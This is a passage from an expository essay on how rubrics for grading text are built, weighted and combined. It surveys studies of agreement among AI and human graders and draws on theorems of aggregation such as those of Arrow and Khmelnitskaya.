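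A set of m checks whose errors have correlation ρ is in effect m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent checks. Twenty checks with uncorrelated errors count as 20. If the correlation is 0.2, they count as only about 4.2, and adding more checks can't raise this above 5. Splitting a coarse criterion into many parts therefore adds little if the grader tends to get the parts wrong together.

To limit such duplication, the method estimates Σ, the matrix of covariances between the checks, and makes the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. For example, suppose three checks have equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is independent of both. If the independent check gets a weight of 1, the correlated checks get about 0.73 each. Together, the pair counts 1.45 times as much as the third check, compared with twice as much under equal weights. That is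 still a lot for two checks that measure almost the same thing, so the method also needs its filter for repetition.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of response pairs. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The other set, PPE, contains about 10,200 pairs with human preferences from a public chatbot site. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each grader chose the better response.

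| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric from the request and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

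The largest gain is 17.7 points, for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, but an ordinary rubric built from sample responses already provides 11.2 of them. The source of the samples also matters. Half of them came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when all of them came from GPT-4o, the method's accuracy fell from 73.3 to 62.3 percent. Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to seeing different styles of reasoning. But many JudgeBench problems have a right answer, and Gemini's responses may have supplied it, in which case GPT-4o could use the rubric to check for that answer.

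The PPE results are better evidence about requests like the one about ice. Ordinary rubrics made both graders slightly worse on PPE, while recursive decomposition improved GPT-4o by 6.6 points and Llama by 4.

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) reused a prompt from this work but filtered the checks after grading, based on the results. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 checks for 1,000 real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, and three AI graders applied them to responses from 16 models. The researchers then removed 35 percent of the checks: those that every model passed or every model failed, those that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and those whose answers changed when a grader repeated them.

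With the checks that remained after filtering, the three graders ranked all 16 models in the same order. When they gave holistic scores, the two graders who differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 ranks. Most of the improvement came from using checks at all, since the graders agreed on at least 14 ranks even without filtering. But agreement between graders doesn't show that the order is right, and the researchers had selected the checks using the same models and graders.

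Filtering also widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47 percent, but arithmetic alone could account for this. A check that every model passes adds the same amount to every total, so removing it leaves the differences between totals unchanged and reduces the number they are divided by. If all the removed checks had been of this kind, dividing by 8,408 instead of 12,920 would have widened the gaps by 54 percent. Deleting "States the correct cause" from the ice rubric because every current model passes it would spread the scores in the same way, but the rubric would then miss a new model that got the physics wrong.

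## Whether the checks are free of judgement

Suppose Ruth adds "Explains clearly" to the rubric for the ice request, which has no check for clarity. Two graders disagree about whether the flawed answer passes, because it mentions hydrogen bonds without saying what they are. Ruth replaces the check with "Defines each technical term", and the answer's author adds a definition: "A hydrogen bond is a weak pull between the positive side of one molecule and the negative side of another." The answer now passes, but Ruth doubts that the definition helps anyone, so she adds "A lay reader can understand each definition". Tom says that "positive side" means nothing to someone without a science background. The other grader says that anyone who has put batteries in a torch will understand it. They are disagreeing about clarity again, but now about one sentence instead of the whole answer.

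Ruth could stop at a fact in the text, such as whether each definition uses only words from a published list of the 3,000 most common. A program can check that. She could stop at a convention, for example by telling all her graders to treat "molecule" as familiar and "positive side" as unfamiliar. Nothing in the answer makes this ruling correct, but graders who have learned it will give the same result. Or she could leave the graders to judge whether each definition is plain enough for this reader. This is a smaller judgement, but it is still evaluative, because a definition that is not plain enough is a poor one.

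Any of the three could count as a checkable criterion if competent graders agree about it, so a check can be checkable and still need judgement. Even the word list needs some, since somebody had to decide that 3,000 words was the right number and that common words are easy to understand. ("Positive" and "side" are both common.)

### An omission that every grader could see

Graders of law essays can agree on a fact and still disagree about how much it should count. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination to three trained examiners and 26 AI graders. Every grader had the same question, official grading regulation, model answer and candidate's answer. The regulation bases the mark on both whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is.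 A correct answer earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good, but at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The examiners' alpha was 0.75 on the ten answers to two of the questions and −0.34, worse than chance, on the five answers to the third.

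The third question was about when a company director's acts bind the company. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion from section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code but did not cite section 1023/1, the exception for people who act in good faith. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe this as a choice between calling the reasoning "good" and calling it "unusable". The gap is large for a candidate who needs about 15 of 30 points to pass.

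Any of the examiners could have checked the text to see whether an answer cited section 1023/1, but the regulation has no rule for how many marks to deduct for leaving it out. The Bar Council could add one, and the examiners would probably agree more, but it would first have to decide what the examination is for. A strict rule makes sense if a lawyer must be able to name the law that decides a case, and a lenient one if it is enough to argue soundly to the right result.

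Of the 26 AI graders, 22 gave average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three averaged between that range and the strict examiner's. The other, GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33 but did not score consistently within the strict examiner's range. A developer who chose an AI grader for its agreement with this panel would therefore tend to get the lenient reading, even if nobody had decided that it was right. This evidence comes from three answers to one question and a single strict examiner, so it does not show how often AI graders miss a minority reading.

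### Agreement on a total and on its parts

Examiners sometimes agree more about a total than about the criteria that make it up. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the marks that three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, six by school students and 24 by four language models. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total.

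Park and Han report agreement as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the essays instead of differences between the readers. For one reader's scores, it is

E / (E + R + D),

where E is the variance between essays, R is the variance that arises because some readers are stricter than others, and D is the remaining variance, including cases where readers rank the essays differently. When the score is the average of three readers, R and D are each divided by 3, because individual readers' quirks partly cancel out.

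| | One reader | Average of three readers |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.605 | 0.821 |
| Creativity of content | 0.185 | 0.405 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.091 | 0.231 |

Only about 9 percent of the variation in one reader's marks for natural phrasing came from differences between the essays. Someone who saw only the figure for the total, 0.821, might have assumed the readers also agreed about the parts.

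One reason for the difference is that a reader who is generous about phrasing may be harsh about evidence, so disagreements can cancel in a total. Another is that the correlation rises when the essays differ more, even if the readers' scores are no closer together. The model essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44. Spelling and suitable formality accounted for 44.7 percent of that gap, and all 72 ratings of the model essays gave full marks for spelling. The spelling criterion has explicit thresholds, so readers can largely settle it by looking for errors.

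The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays. They recorded a guess about the author of each new essay as they scored it. If they all took an essay for a student's, that shared guess could have made their totals more alike. With only six student essays, the exact figures could easily differ in another sample. But they are enough to show that a reliable total can contain unreliable criteria, so splitting a verdict into smaller questions does not by itself make the answers more uniform.

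### Level descriptions and what raters already know

If a criterion depends on a convention, a grader who knows only the criterion's wording may apply it differently from people who learned the convention. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI graders with human raters on nine sets of texts. The AI graders were three language models and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted answers without an explanation.

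The clearest contrast comes from 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, and the AI graders received the raters' descriptions of each score level. For cohesion, the descriptions include features a grader can find in an essay, such as transitional words and repeated or faulty links between sentences. For grammar, the descriptions differ only in the number of errors: "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", and "few or no".

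| | Cohesion | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and the three language models, same level as the human label | 35.8–44.6% | 0.4–19.0% |
| One human rater, same level as the other | 45.3% | 50.4% |

Jev and the language models came close to the human standard on cohesion but fell far below it on grammar, where they usually chose a lower level than the raters did. For example, both raters gave one essay a 2 for grammar, while all the graders in this comparison gave it a 1. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cited errors in virtually every clause, which it matched to the word "throughout". Its description of the errors may well have been accurate, but the raters had learned to score essays by teenagers who were still learning English, and among those essays this one may have had only "many" errors.

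If so, the AI graders' errors came mostly from misjudging where the levels begin and end. Across all six traits, Jev and the language models matched the human label on 13.4 to 29.8 percent of ratings. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every score by one level, agreement rose to between 46.8 and 59.6 percent, compared with 51.4 percent between the two raters. The researchers chose this adjustment after seeing the results, so it suggests this explanation but doesn't test it.

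Other explanations are possible. The instructions described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have made the graders too strict, and the six traits differ in more ways than whether their descriptions name something visible. The Decider, which received the same descriptions, also doesn't fit the pattern. It reached about 41 to 43 percent on grammar, depending on how it was asked, and did best on syntax. A better test would be to rewrite the grammar levels in terms of visible features, but nobody has done this yet.

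A convention can even conflict with the wording of a criterion. In one set of chatbot replies, raters had to judge whether each reply made good use of a fact supplied with the conversation. For 18 replies, the fact field contained only a marker meaning that there was no fact. The human raters marked the criterion as met for all 18. Each of the three language models marked it as not met for 12 or 13, and Gemini's stated reason was that there was no fact to use. A developer who measured accuracy by agreement with the raters would count these "not met" marks as mistakes, though they followed the wording more closely than the raters' marks did.

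### Ambiguity collapse

The strict examiner can at least defend the low mark to a colleague. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry about contested words being given a single meaning without any such defence. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model settles on one of a word's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the ways people normally discuss and challenge its meaning.

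OpenAI proposed a rubric for detecting political bias, in which a model grades other models' answers. The rubric includes phrases such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different political views understand differently. The grader has to choose an interpretation to give a score. The score then looks as if it followed from the rubric alone, and the developer may never learn that the grader made a choice.

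Ruth's check has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Lay reader" could mean an adult who has forgotten school science or a child who has not yet studied it. An AI grader that assumes the reader is an adult might accept "positive side" and report only "yes".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a word such as "tall" has one meaning with no sharp boundary. Ruth could remove the ambiguity in "lay reader" by defining it as an adult who studied no science after the age of 16. Her graders would still have to decide how much such an adult has to grasp before they "understand" the definition of a hydrogen bond. More definitions can reduce the number of unclear cases, but they rarely eliminate them.

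People also decide what ambiguous words mean, often by habit and without noticing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that institutions such as courts give reasons for their interpretations, and that people can identify who made a decision and appeal it. The Thai examiners could work that way if they met to discuss their marks, but a lone essay marker who never explains a grade does not. The contrast is therefore between procedures that have these safeguards and those that don't, and a human grader may follow either kind.

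One remedy they describe is to give a model several paraphrases of the same policy and send a case to a person if the results differ. This should catch words that a model interprets inconsistently, but it would miss a contested word that the model always interprets the same way. Most of the 26 AI graders of the bar examination leaned towards the same reading, so comparing several models might not have revealed the problem either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between models can give the impression that only one reading was ever possible. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

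### Whether a verdict moves when it should

Graders could agree on every answer and still be measuring the wrong thing. For example, two graders who both pass every definition agree perfectly, but neither is assessing clarity. Their scores lack construct validity, which is psychologists' term for the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a test with two parts. If someone edits a text in a way that preserves the quality in question, the verdict should stay the same. If the edit changes the quality enough to change the correct verdict, the grader's verdict should change too. They define

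S = the share of quality-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same,

R = the share of quality-changing edits after which the verdict changes.

A grader who always says yes has S = 1 and R = 0. One who changes the verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both of these useless graders 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

They applied the test to overclaiming, or stating a scientific claim more broadly or firmly than the evidence supports. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for example by turning a claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin into a claim about all basins. Others made the claim firmer by deleting "may", adding a word such as "substantially", or removing the conditions under which the researchers had observed the effect. The edits that should have made no difference changed the formatting,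 the level of formality or the order of clauses.

Three annotators judged whether each of 478 edited sentences claimed more than the original, without knowing which version was the edit. The researchers kept an edit only if the majority judgement matched its intended effect, and they dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75 percent of the time. Seven AI graders then scored the sentences. The researchers turned the scores into verdicts with a cut-off for each grader, chosen so that S was at least 0.90.

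On average, the graders kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed it after fewer than one in three edits that overstated a claim (R = 0.319). They changed it more often when an edit widened the claim's scope (0.383) than when it made the claim firmer (0.262), and deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21 percent of the time. The most sensitive grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561.

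These figures apply to overclaiming in scientific claims and do not show how sensitive AI graders are to clarity or elegance. Most of the seven graders were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. A grader might also have noticed a change but given the edited claim a score on the same side of the cut-off. Still, the results suggest that a grader can answer a check such as "Claims no more than the evidence supports" very consistently and miss most of the faults the check is meant to catch.

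The test depends on annotators' judgement of what an edit changed. Chen and colleagues had meant to include edits that only added detail, such as a short phrase explaining what a named thing is, but annotators agreed about these only 40 percent of the time. A later batch consisted of 46 sentences padded with extra words, after the researchers had removed phrases such as "as is well known". One annotator still saw a change in what the sentence claimed in 32 cases, while the other two almost never did. The annotators' instructions did not cover whether describing something more precisely changes a claim about it. The researchers reasonably excluded both kinds of edit, so S and R cover only the edits whose effect people could agree on.

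### Does splitting a judgement only move it?

A critic of rubrics could argue from all of this that breaking a question of quality into smaller questions only moves the judgement elsewhere. "Is the reasoning good?" becomes "How much does the missing section matter?", and "Is it clear?" becomes "Would a lay reader follow this definition?" Someone still has to judge the answers. If the rubric's author settles the new question with a rule, the author makes the judgement instead of the grader, and if an AI grader settles it silently, nobody can see the judgement.

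The critic is right that the checks still require judgement, but it can matter a great deal where that judgement is made. If the Thai examiners had given only overall marks of 7 and 2, nobody would have known why the marks differed. Because the regulation separated the final answer from the reasoning, the researchers could trace most of the difference to one missing citation. A committee could discuss that citation in an afternoon and apply its decision to every candidate.

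Smaller judgements are also easier to test. If Ruth and Tom disagree about "positive side", they can ask ten people without a science background to read the definition and explain it in their own words. The result might not settle every case, but it would give one of them a reason to change their mind. More evidence may not help if they disagree about whether the whole ice answer is good, since they may weigh its qualities differently.

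This advantage depends on graders recording how they interpreted a check and on somebody having the authority to correct them. A bare "yes" from an AI grader meets neither condition. Ruth could ask the grader to quote the definition and say what it assumed the reader knew. She could then overrule the assumption and give the grader her ruling to apply to later answers. However, an early ruling might become a default that nobody reconsiders when the readers change.

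However, some small judgements are no easier to correct. The Korean readers could have argued about whether a single phrase was unnatural and found no test to settle it, since a survey of Korean speakers might have been just as divided. Splitting a verdict helps most if the parts include questions of fact, or questions that people know how to investigate.

### Checkability and relevance

A rubric author who wants graders to agree has a reason to keep only the purely factual checks. In the Korean study, the students' essays had the highest average, or tied for it, on natural phrasing and both creativity criteria, but the readers agreed poorly on all three. Removing those criteria might well have made the rubric more reliable, but it would have left out the qualities on which the students did best and widened the language models' lead from 18.35 points to about 23.3.

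The two-part test shows the same difficulty in a single check. "Defines each technical term" has a high S for clarity, because rewording a definition in equally plain language doesn't change the answer. It has a low R, because replacing a plain definition with a baffling one doesn't change the answer either. "A lay reader can understand each definition" should have a higher R, since it tests the quality that changed. But graders will disagree about it more often, and some will change their answer after a harmless rewording.

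Some features are both easy to check and relevant to quality. For example, it is easy to check whether an explanation of why ice floats states that water expands when it freezes, and that fact is central to the explanation. Checkability and relevance conflict most for qualities such as clarity, which depend on how a text affects its readers, because the text alone may not be enough to settle whether it is clear.

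Ruth could instead give each answer to ten people without a science background, ask them afterwards why a full bottle splits in the freezer, and pass the answer if eight explain it correctly. This check is closer to what the user wanted than any list of common words, and graders would probably agree about most of the explanations. But it would take ten people and several minutes for every answer, so a developer with thousands of answers to grade would probably ask an AI grader to predict the result. Ruth would still have to choose the question, the pass mark, and how wrong an explanation can be before it fails.

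## How separate checks are combined into one verdict

Once a grader has answered every check, an aggregation rule turns the answers into a verdict. The ice rubric used a weighted sum, with 5 points for the correct cause, 4 for explaining any technical terms and 3 for keeping to 150 words.

Two new answers show how much this choice matters. Neither contains a false statement. Answer A gives the correct cause but is 260 words long and mentions hydrogen bonds and crystal lattices without explaining them. Answer B uses 90 plain words to describe icebergs and fish that survive the winter under a frozen pond, but never explains why ice floats.

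### Four rules for the same answers

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| All-must-pass | Fails | Fails |
| Cause required, then a sum over the rest | Survives, with 0 of 7 points | Fails |
| Overall reading of the criteria | Grader decides | Grader decides |

B has the higher total, although the user asked why ice floats and only A gives the reason. If the author makes the cause a required item, only A qualifies. The all-must-pass rule accepts the plodding and elegant answers but rejects both A and B, so it can't be used to choose between them. In an overall reading, the grader considers all the criteria together and gives one verdict. Many graders would probably prefer A, but another might decide that a reader without a science background gets nothing from either, and the written criteria don't settle which grader is right.

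A weighted sum of yes-or-no checks can give the same results as some of the other rules. If the cause were worth 12 points, every answer that gave it would outrank every answer that didn't, because the remaining checks, including the 4-point penalty for a false statement, can separate two answers by at most 11 points. A would score 12/19, or 0.63, and B 7/19, or 0.37. Setting the pass mark at full marks gives the all-must-pass rule. If each check is worth one point, a pass mark one point lower allows one failed check.

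Counting passes loses information, whatever the pass mark. D’Ambrosio and Hedden object to rules that count how many dimensions reach a threshold, because these rules treat two things as equal when they reach the same thresholds, even if one ranks higher on every dimension. This does little harm if the rubric only has to reject bad answers, but it matters when a developer wants to know which of two acceptable answers is better.

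### Features whose worth depends on one another

The last sentence of the elegant answer mentions the extra room that split the bottle, which works because the answer opened with the bottle. If the same sentence ended the plodding answer without the opening example, the reader would wonder which bottle it meant.

Suppose a rubric gives *a* points for opening with the bottle and *b* points for returning to it at the end. An answer with only the ending should score lower than an answer with neither, so *b* must be negative. But an answer with both should score higher than one with only the opening, so *b* must also be positive, and no weights can meet both conditions.

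The philosopher G. E. Moore called wholes of this kind organic unities in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that nobody should assume a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values. In his view, the awareness of a beautiful object is worth far more than the sum of what the awareness and the object would each be worth alone.

An author can repair the bottle rubric by adding a check for the combination. If the opening scores 1, the ending scores −2 and having both adds 4, an answer with both scores 3 in total. But ten criteria form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and any of these could interact. Most of the interactions are probably negligible, but the author has to compare whole answers to find the ones that aren't.

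The philosopher Ruth Chang draws the more radical conclusion from organic unities that improving something in one respect, while leaving it just as good in every other, can make it worse overall. One of her examples is a murder-mystery epilogue to *Pride and Prejudice*, which might add literary merit in one respect but spoil the novel. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) reply in *Dimensions of value* that if the epilogue upsets the novel's balance, balance is another respect in which the novel has become worse.

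They illustrate this with two lives. One scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and the other scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If balance equals −2 times the difference between these scores, the first life gets 0 for balance and the second gets −100. The three scores then add up to 100 for the first life and 50 for the second.

Hedden and Muñoz treat "too much of a good thing" in a similar way. If a good latte needs a certain ratio of milk to coffee, the relevant dimension is how close the latte comes to that ratio. The ice request likewise set a target of about 150 words. A check for closeness to 150 would reject the curt 29-word answer, which passed "Keeps to 150 words".

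Closeness to 150 is easy to check, but scoring balance usually requires a grader to read the whole answer and judge how well its parts fit together. The author can still write the verdict as a sum, but one of the numbers then comes from a judgement very like the overall one the rubric was supposed to replace.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed evidence that sums giving every predictor equal weight often do as well as experts with the same information, or better. The outcomes to predict included whether psychiatric patients had a diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis, what grades graduate students received, and how faculty later rated their students. If interactions between features mattered a great deal, experts who considered each case as a whole should have done better than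 the sums. Dawes thought people were much better at choosing what to look at than at combining it.

The choice of weights often matters less than one might expect. Suppose the three positive checks in the ice rubric vary independently and by the same amount across a set of answers. The correlation between a sum with weights 5, 4 and 3 and a sum with equal weights is then

(5 + 4 + 3) / (√(5² + 4² + 3²) × √3) = 12/12.25 = 0.98.

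Weighting each check carefully would produce nearly the same ranking as giving every check one point.

The results of Shen and colleagues fit this pattern. When a language model assigned weights to the checks from their recursive method, graders were 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points more accurate than with equal weights, depending on the grader and benchmark. The choice of checks made a larger difference. Ordinary rubrics did much better when their author had seen sample responses.

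Dawes's evidence supports using a sum to predict outcomes, but only within limits. Researchers could compare the sum with a known outcome, such as grades or a diagnosis, whereas an explanation of why ice floats has no such outcome unless someone tests its readers. The predictors were also mostly things like test scores, for which higher is generally better, while returning to the bottle is good in some answers and bad in others. A sum can also predict well on average but be badly wrong about an unusual case. If only two of 200 ice answers resemble B, ranking them too high barely lowers the correlation, but users who receive them still get worse answers than the ranking suggests.

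### Criteria without a common scale

A weighted sum also assumes that, once weighted, a point for one criterion is worth as much as a point for another. The basis for that comparison is not obvious. Suppose a grader can only rank three drafts by vividness. Numbering the ranks 1, 2 and 10 gives the same information as numbering them 1, 2 and 3, but it could change which draft has the highest total.

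One way to avoid this is to use only the rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes the same problem for groups of people, where a procedure has to derive a collective ranking from each person's preferences. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply it to criteria by treating each one as a voter. Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Here are example rankings of three drafts, X, Y and Z.

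| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | X | Y | Z |
| Ease of following | Y | Z | X |
| Memorability | Z | X | Y |

If X beats Y on two criteria out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, majority voting across the criteria gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With at least three alternatives, any rule that uses only the separate rankings, always produces a consistent overall ranking and meets a few other modest conditions must let one voter decide every comparison on which that voter has a strict preference.

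Some criteria provide more than a ranking. On an interval scale such as Celsius, differences are meaningful but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. On a ratio scale such as reading time, zero is meaningful too, so one text can take twice as long to read as another. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about criteria that differ in this way. The theorem applies when the criteria fall into at least two groups and amounts in one group can't be compared with amounts in another.

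1. The rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever scores the answers have.
2. Only the scores matter. Answers with the same scores on every criterion are equally good, and a comparison of two answers depends only on their own scores.
3. An answer that is better on every criterion is better overall.
4. If one answer is better than another, sufficiently small changes in their scores do not reverse the order.
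5. Replacing a group's scale with an equivalent one, such as Celsius with Fahrenheit, does not change the ranking, even if the other groups keep their scales.
6. No single group of criteria determines the whole ranking.

No rule meets all six conditions. Any rule that meets the first five uses only the criteria in one group, even when the answers tie on those criteria. If the criteria within that group also aren't comparable with one another, a single criterion determines every verdict.

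For example, suppose graders can rank drafts by vividness, and can measure ease of following on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. Draft X scores 1 for vividness and 0 for ease, and draft Y scores 0 for vividness and 1 for ease.

Suppose the rule prefers X. Condition 5 allows someone to relabel an ease score of 1 as 1,000 and leave vividness alone. X must still win, so one step of vividness now outweighs 1,000 steps of ease. Stretching and shifting the two scales can turn this comparison into any other in which one draft is more vivid and the other is easier to follow, so the more vivid draft always wins. If the rule prefers Y, the easier draft always wins by the same argument.

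The rule can't rank X and Y as equal. If it did, every conflict between vividness and ease would be a tie, so a draft with scores of 2 and 0.5 would also tie with Y. That draft would then be equal to X, even though it beats X on both criteria.

If the more vivid draft ranks higher whenever vividness and ease conflict, condition 4 prevents ease from breaking ties. Suppose the easier of two equally vivid drafts ranked higher. Any gain in the other draft's vividness, however small, would then reverse the order, which condition 4 rules out.

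Dropping condition 4 is one of several solutions Hedden and Nebel consider. This permits strict priorities, where later criteria count only when earlier ones are tied. They find this extreme for many concepts, because the slightest difference on one criterion outweighs any difference on those below it. Strict priority is less extreme for a yes-or-no check such as "States the correct cause", which has no slight differences.

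Another option is to let the weights depend on something besides the scores. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggested that simplicity might count for more in physics than in ecology. Hedden and Nebel suspect that in such cases nobody has yet properly identified the underlying criteria. This option also does little for a rubric that covers a single request, because the subject and the reader stay the same.

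Hedden and Nebel choose to reject condition 5. If an ease score changes from 1 to 1,000, someone may have relabelled the same amount of ease, or the draft may have become much easier to follow. A good rule should ignore relabelling, but it can respond to a real change. Hedden and Nebel therefore replace bare numbers with the amounts they stand for, such as "5 kilograms" instead of "5". A rule could then treat a particular step in vividness as worth the difference in ease between two specified drafts, and renumbering the scales wouldn't change that comparison.

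The points in a rubric set exchange rates of this sort. Khmelnitskaya's theorem shows that the separate scores alone can't determine these rates, though it doesn't show that the rates are arbitrary. Ruth and Tom gave the ice answers the same scores and still needed some other reason, such as why the user wanted the explanation, to choose between their weights.

### How checks add up to strictness

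An author who uses the all-must-pass rule doesn't need exchange rates, but every added check gives a good answer another chance to fail. Suppose a rubric has ten checks, and each wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers. A good answer passes any one check with probability 0.95. If the mistakes are independent, it passes all ten with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If an answer must pass all ten checks in a rubric, and each check wrongly fails 5 percent of good answers independently of the others, the rubric rejects about 40 percent of good answers, even though each check looks accurate. The pass rate for good answers would be 95 percent if the mistakes all fell on the same answers, and only 50 percent if no answer had more than one. Allowing one failed check raises the pass rate for independent mistakes to 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 91 percent.

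Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found much larger effects with security reports. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems, each with two planted security problems, and prepared 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. A flawed report missed a problem, made one up, gave the wrong location for one or exaggerated the impact of one. One of the researchers wrote six checks for each system, and the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve from a description of the system. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the reports. The table gives the percentage of correct reports that passed.

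| Checks | Answered yes or no | Read as one paragraph | Each scored from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six written by a researcher | 95.8 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Twelve written by a model | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |

Both sets caught every flawed report. Using only the eight most important generated checks lowered the pass rate for correct reports to 2.1 percent. Replacing the grader with either of two other Claude models changed the yes-or-no results by only a few points.

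Most of the generated checks that failed correct reports required something the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Just one such check fails nearly every correct report, so the number of checks was not the main problem. Increasing the number of the researcher's checks from two to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52 to 100 percent without failing any more correct reports.

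The researcher had an advantage because they wrote the checks with the planted problems in mind. When the team later added a real problem that the checks did not cover, the checks flagged none of the 12 reports that omitted it.

The rule for combining checks also made a large difference. Another generated rubric, with four to ten checks for each system, passed 2 of 36 correct reports (5.6 percent). A model reworded the rubric over three rounds, but the pass rate stayed the same. Allowing one failed check raised it to 25 reports (69.4 percent), with the original checks and the grader's answers unchanged.

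The looser rule can miss a serious flaw that triggers only one check. A revised version of this rubric caught all 72 flawed reports in the larger test set, but 24 of them failed only one check and would have passed if one failure were allowed. An author who knows which checks are essential can make them required and allow a failure among the rest.

A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of strictness. The rubric that passed 5.6 percent of correct reports caught 98.6 percent of flawed ones, so its accuracy depends on the share of flawed reports in the test set. It gets 89 percent of its verdicts right if nine out of ten reports are flawed, but only 52 percent, barely above chance, if half are. Asgari and colleagues therefore report the two rates separately.

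Another test applied ten general checks to 160 AI-written responses from RAGTruth, a public collection of answers and news summaries in which people had marked statements that the source did not support. Half of the responses were faithful to their source. When the grader answered each check separately and a response had to pass them all, 41 percent of the faithful responses passed, compared with 75 percent when the grader read the same checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict.

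One check ruled out any inference beyond what the source directly supports, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it. Answering a question from several passages often requires a small inference, which the annotators had accepted. Asgari and colleagues suggest that a grader who reads the standard as a whole does not fail an otherwise faithful response over one borderline inference. The paragraph made no such difference with the security reports, presumably because a missing recommendation is not a borderline case.

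An overall reading can correct a rule that is too rigid, but it leaves no record of which lapses the grader allowed. The grader may also have made little use of the paragraph, since it passed 81 percent of the faithful responses when it had no criteria.

### Sharing the blame for a failed answer

If good answers keep failing a rubric that requires every check to pass, the rubric's author needs to know which checks are responsible. Counting how often each check fails is misleading, because an answer that fails three checks is still only one rejected answer. Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility among the checks with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add when they join, across every order in which the group could have formed.

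Here the members are the checks. Let F be the set of checks that an answer fails, and |F| the number of checks in F. Each failed check's share is 1/|F|, for the following reasons.

1. An empty rubric passes everything. Add the checks one at a time, in random order.
2. The verdict changes from pass to fail when the first check in F arrives, and later checks cannot change it back.
3. A check outside F never changes the verdict, so its share is 0.
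4. Each check in F is equally likely to arrive first, so it changes the verdict with probability 1/|F|. That is its average contribution.

The |F| shares of 1/|F| add up to 1, so every rejected answer counts exactly once. The proof assumes that a grader's answer to one check does not depend on which other checks are in the rubric. In the security experiment, moving a check to a longer or shorter list changed 2.1 to 3.5 percent of the grader's answers, about as many as changed in some simple repeats.

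Applying this to the ice rubric requires rewriting the negative check as "Contains no false statement". Suppose Ruth thinks answer A, answer B and the earlier flawed answer are bad, and a 153-word version of the plodding answer is good. The grader, however, reads "Keeps to 150 words" strictly and fails the 153-word version.

| Answer | Ruth's label | Failed checks | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
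| A | Bad | Technical terms, length | 1/2 |
| B | Bad | Cause | 1 |
| Flawed | Bad | Technical terms, false statement | 1/2 |
| Plodding, 153 words | Good | Length | 1 |

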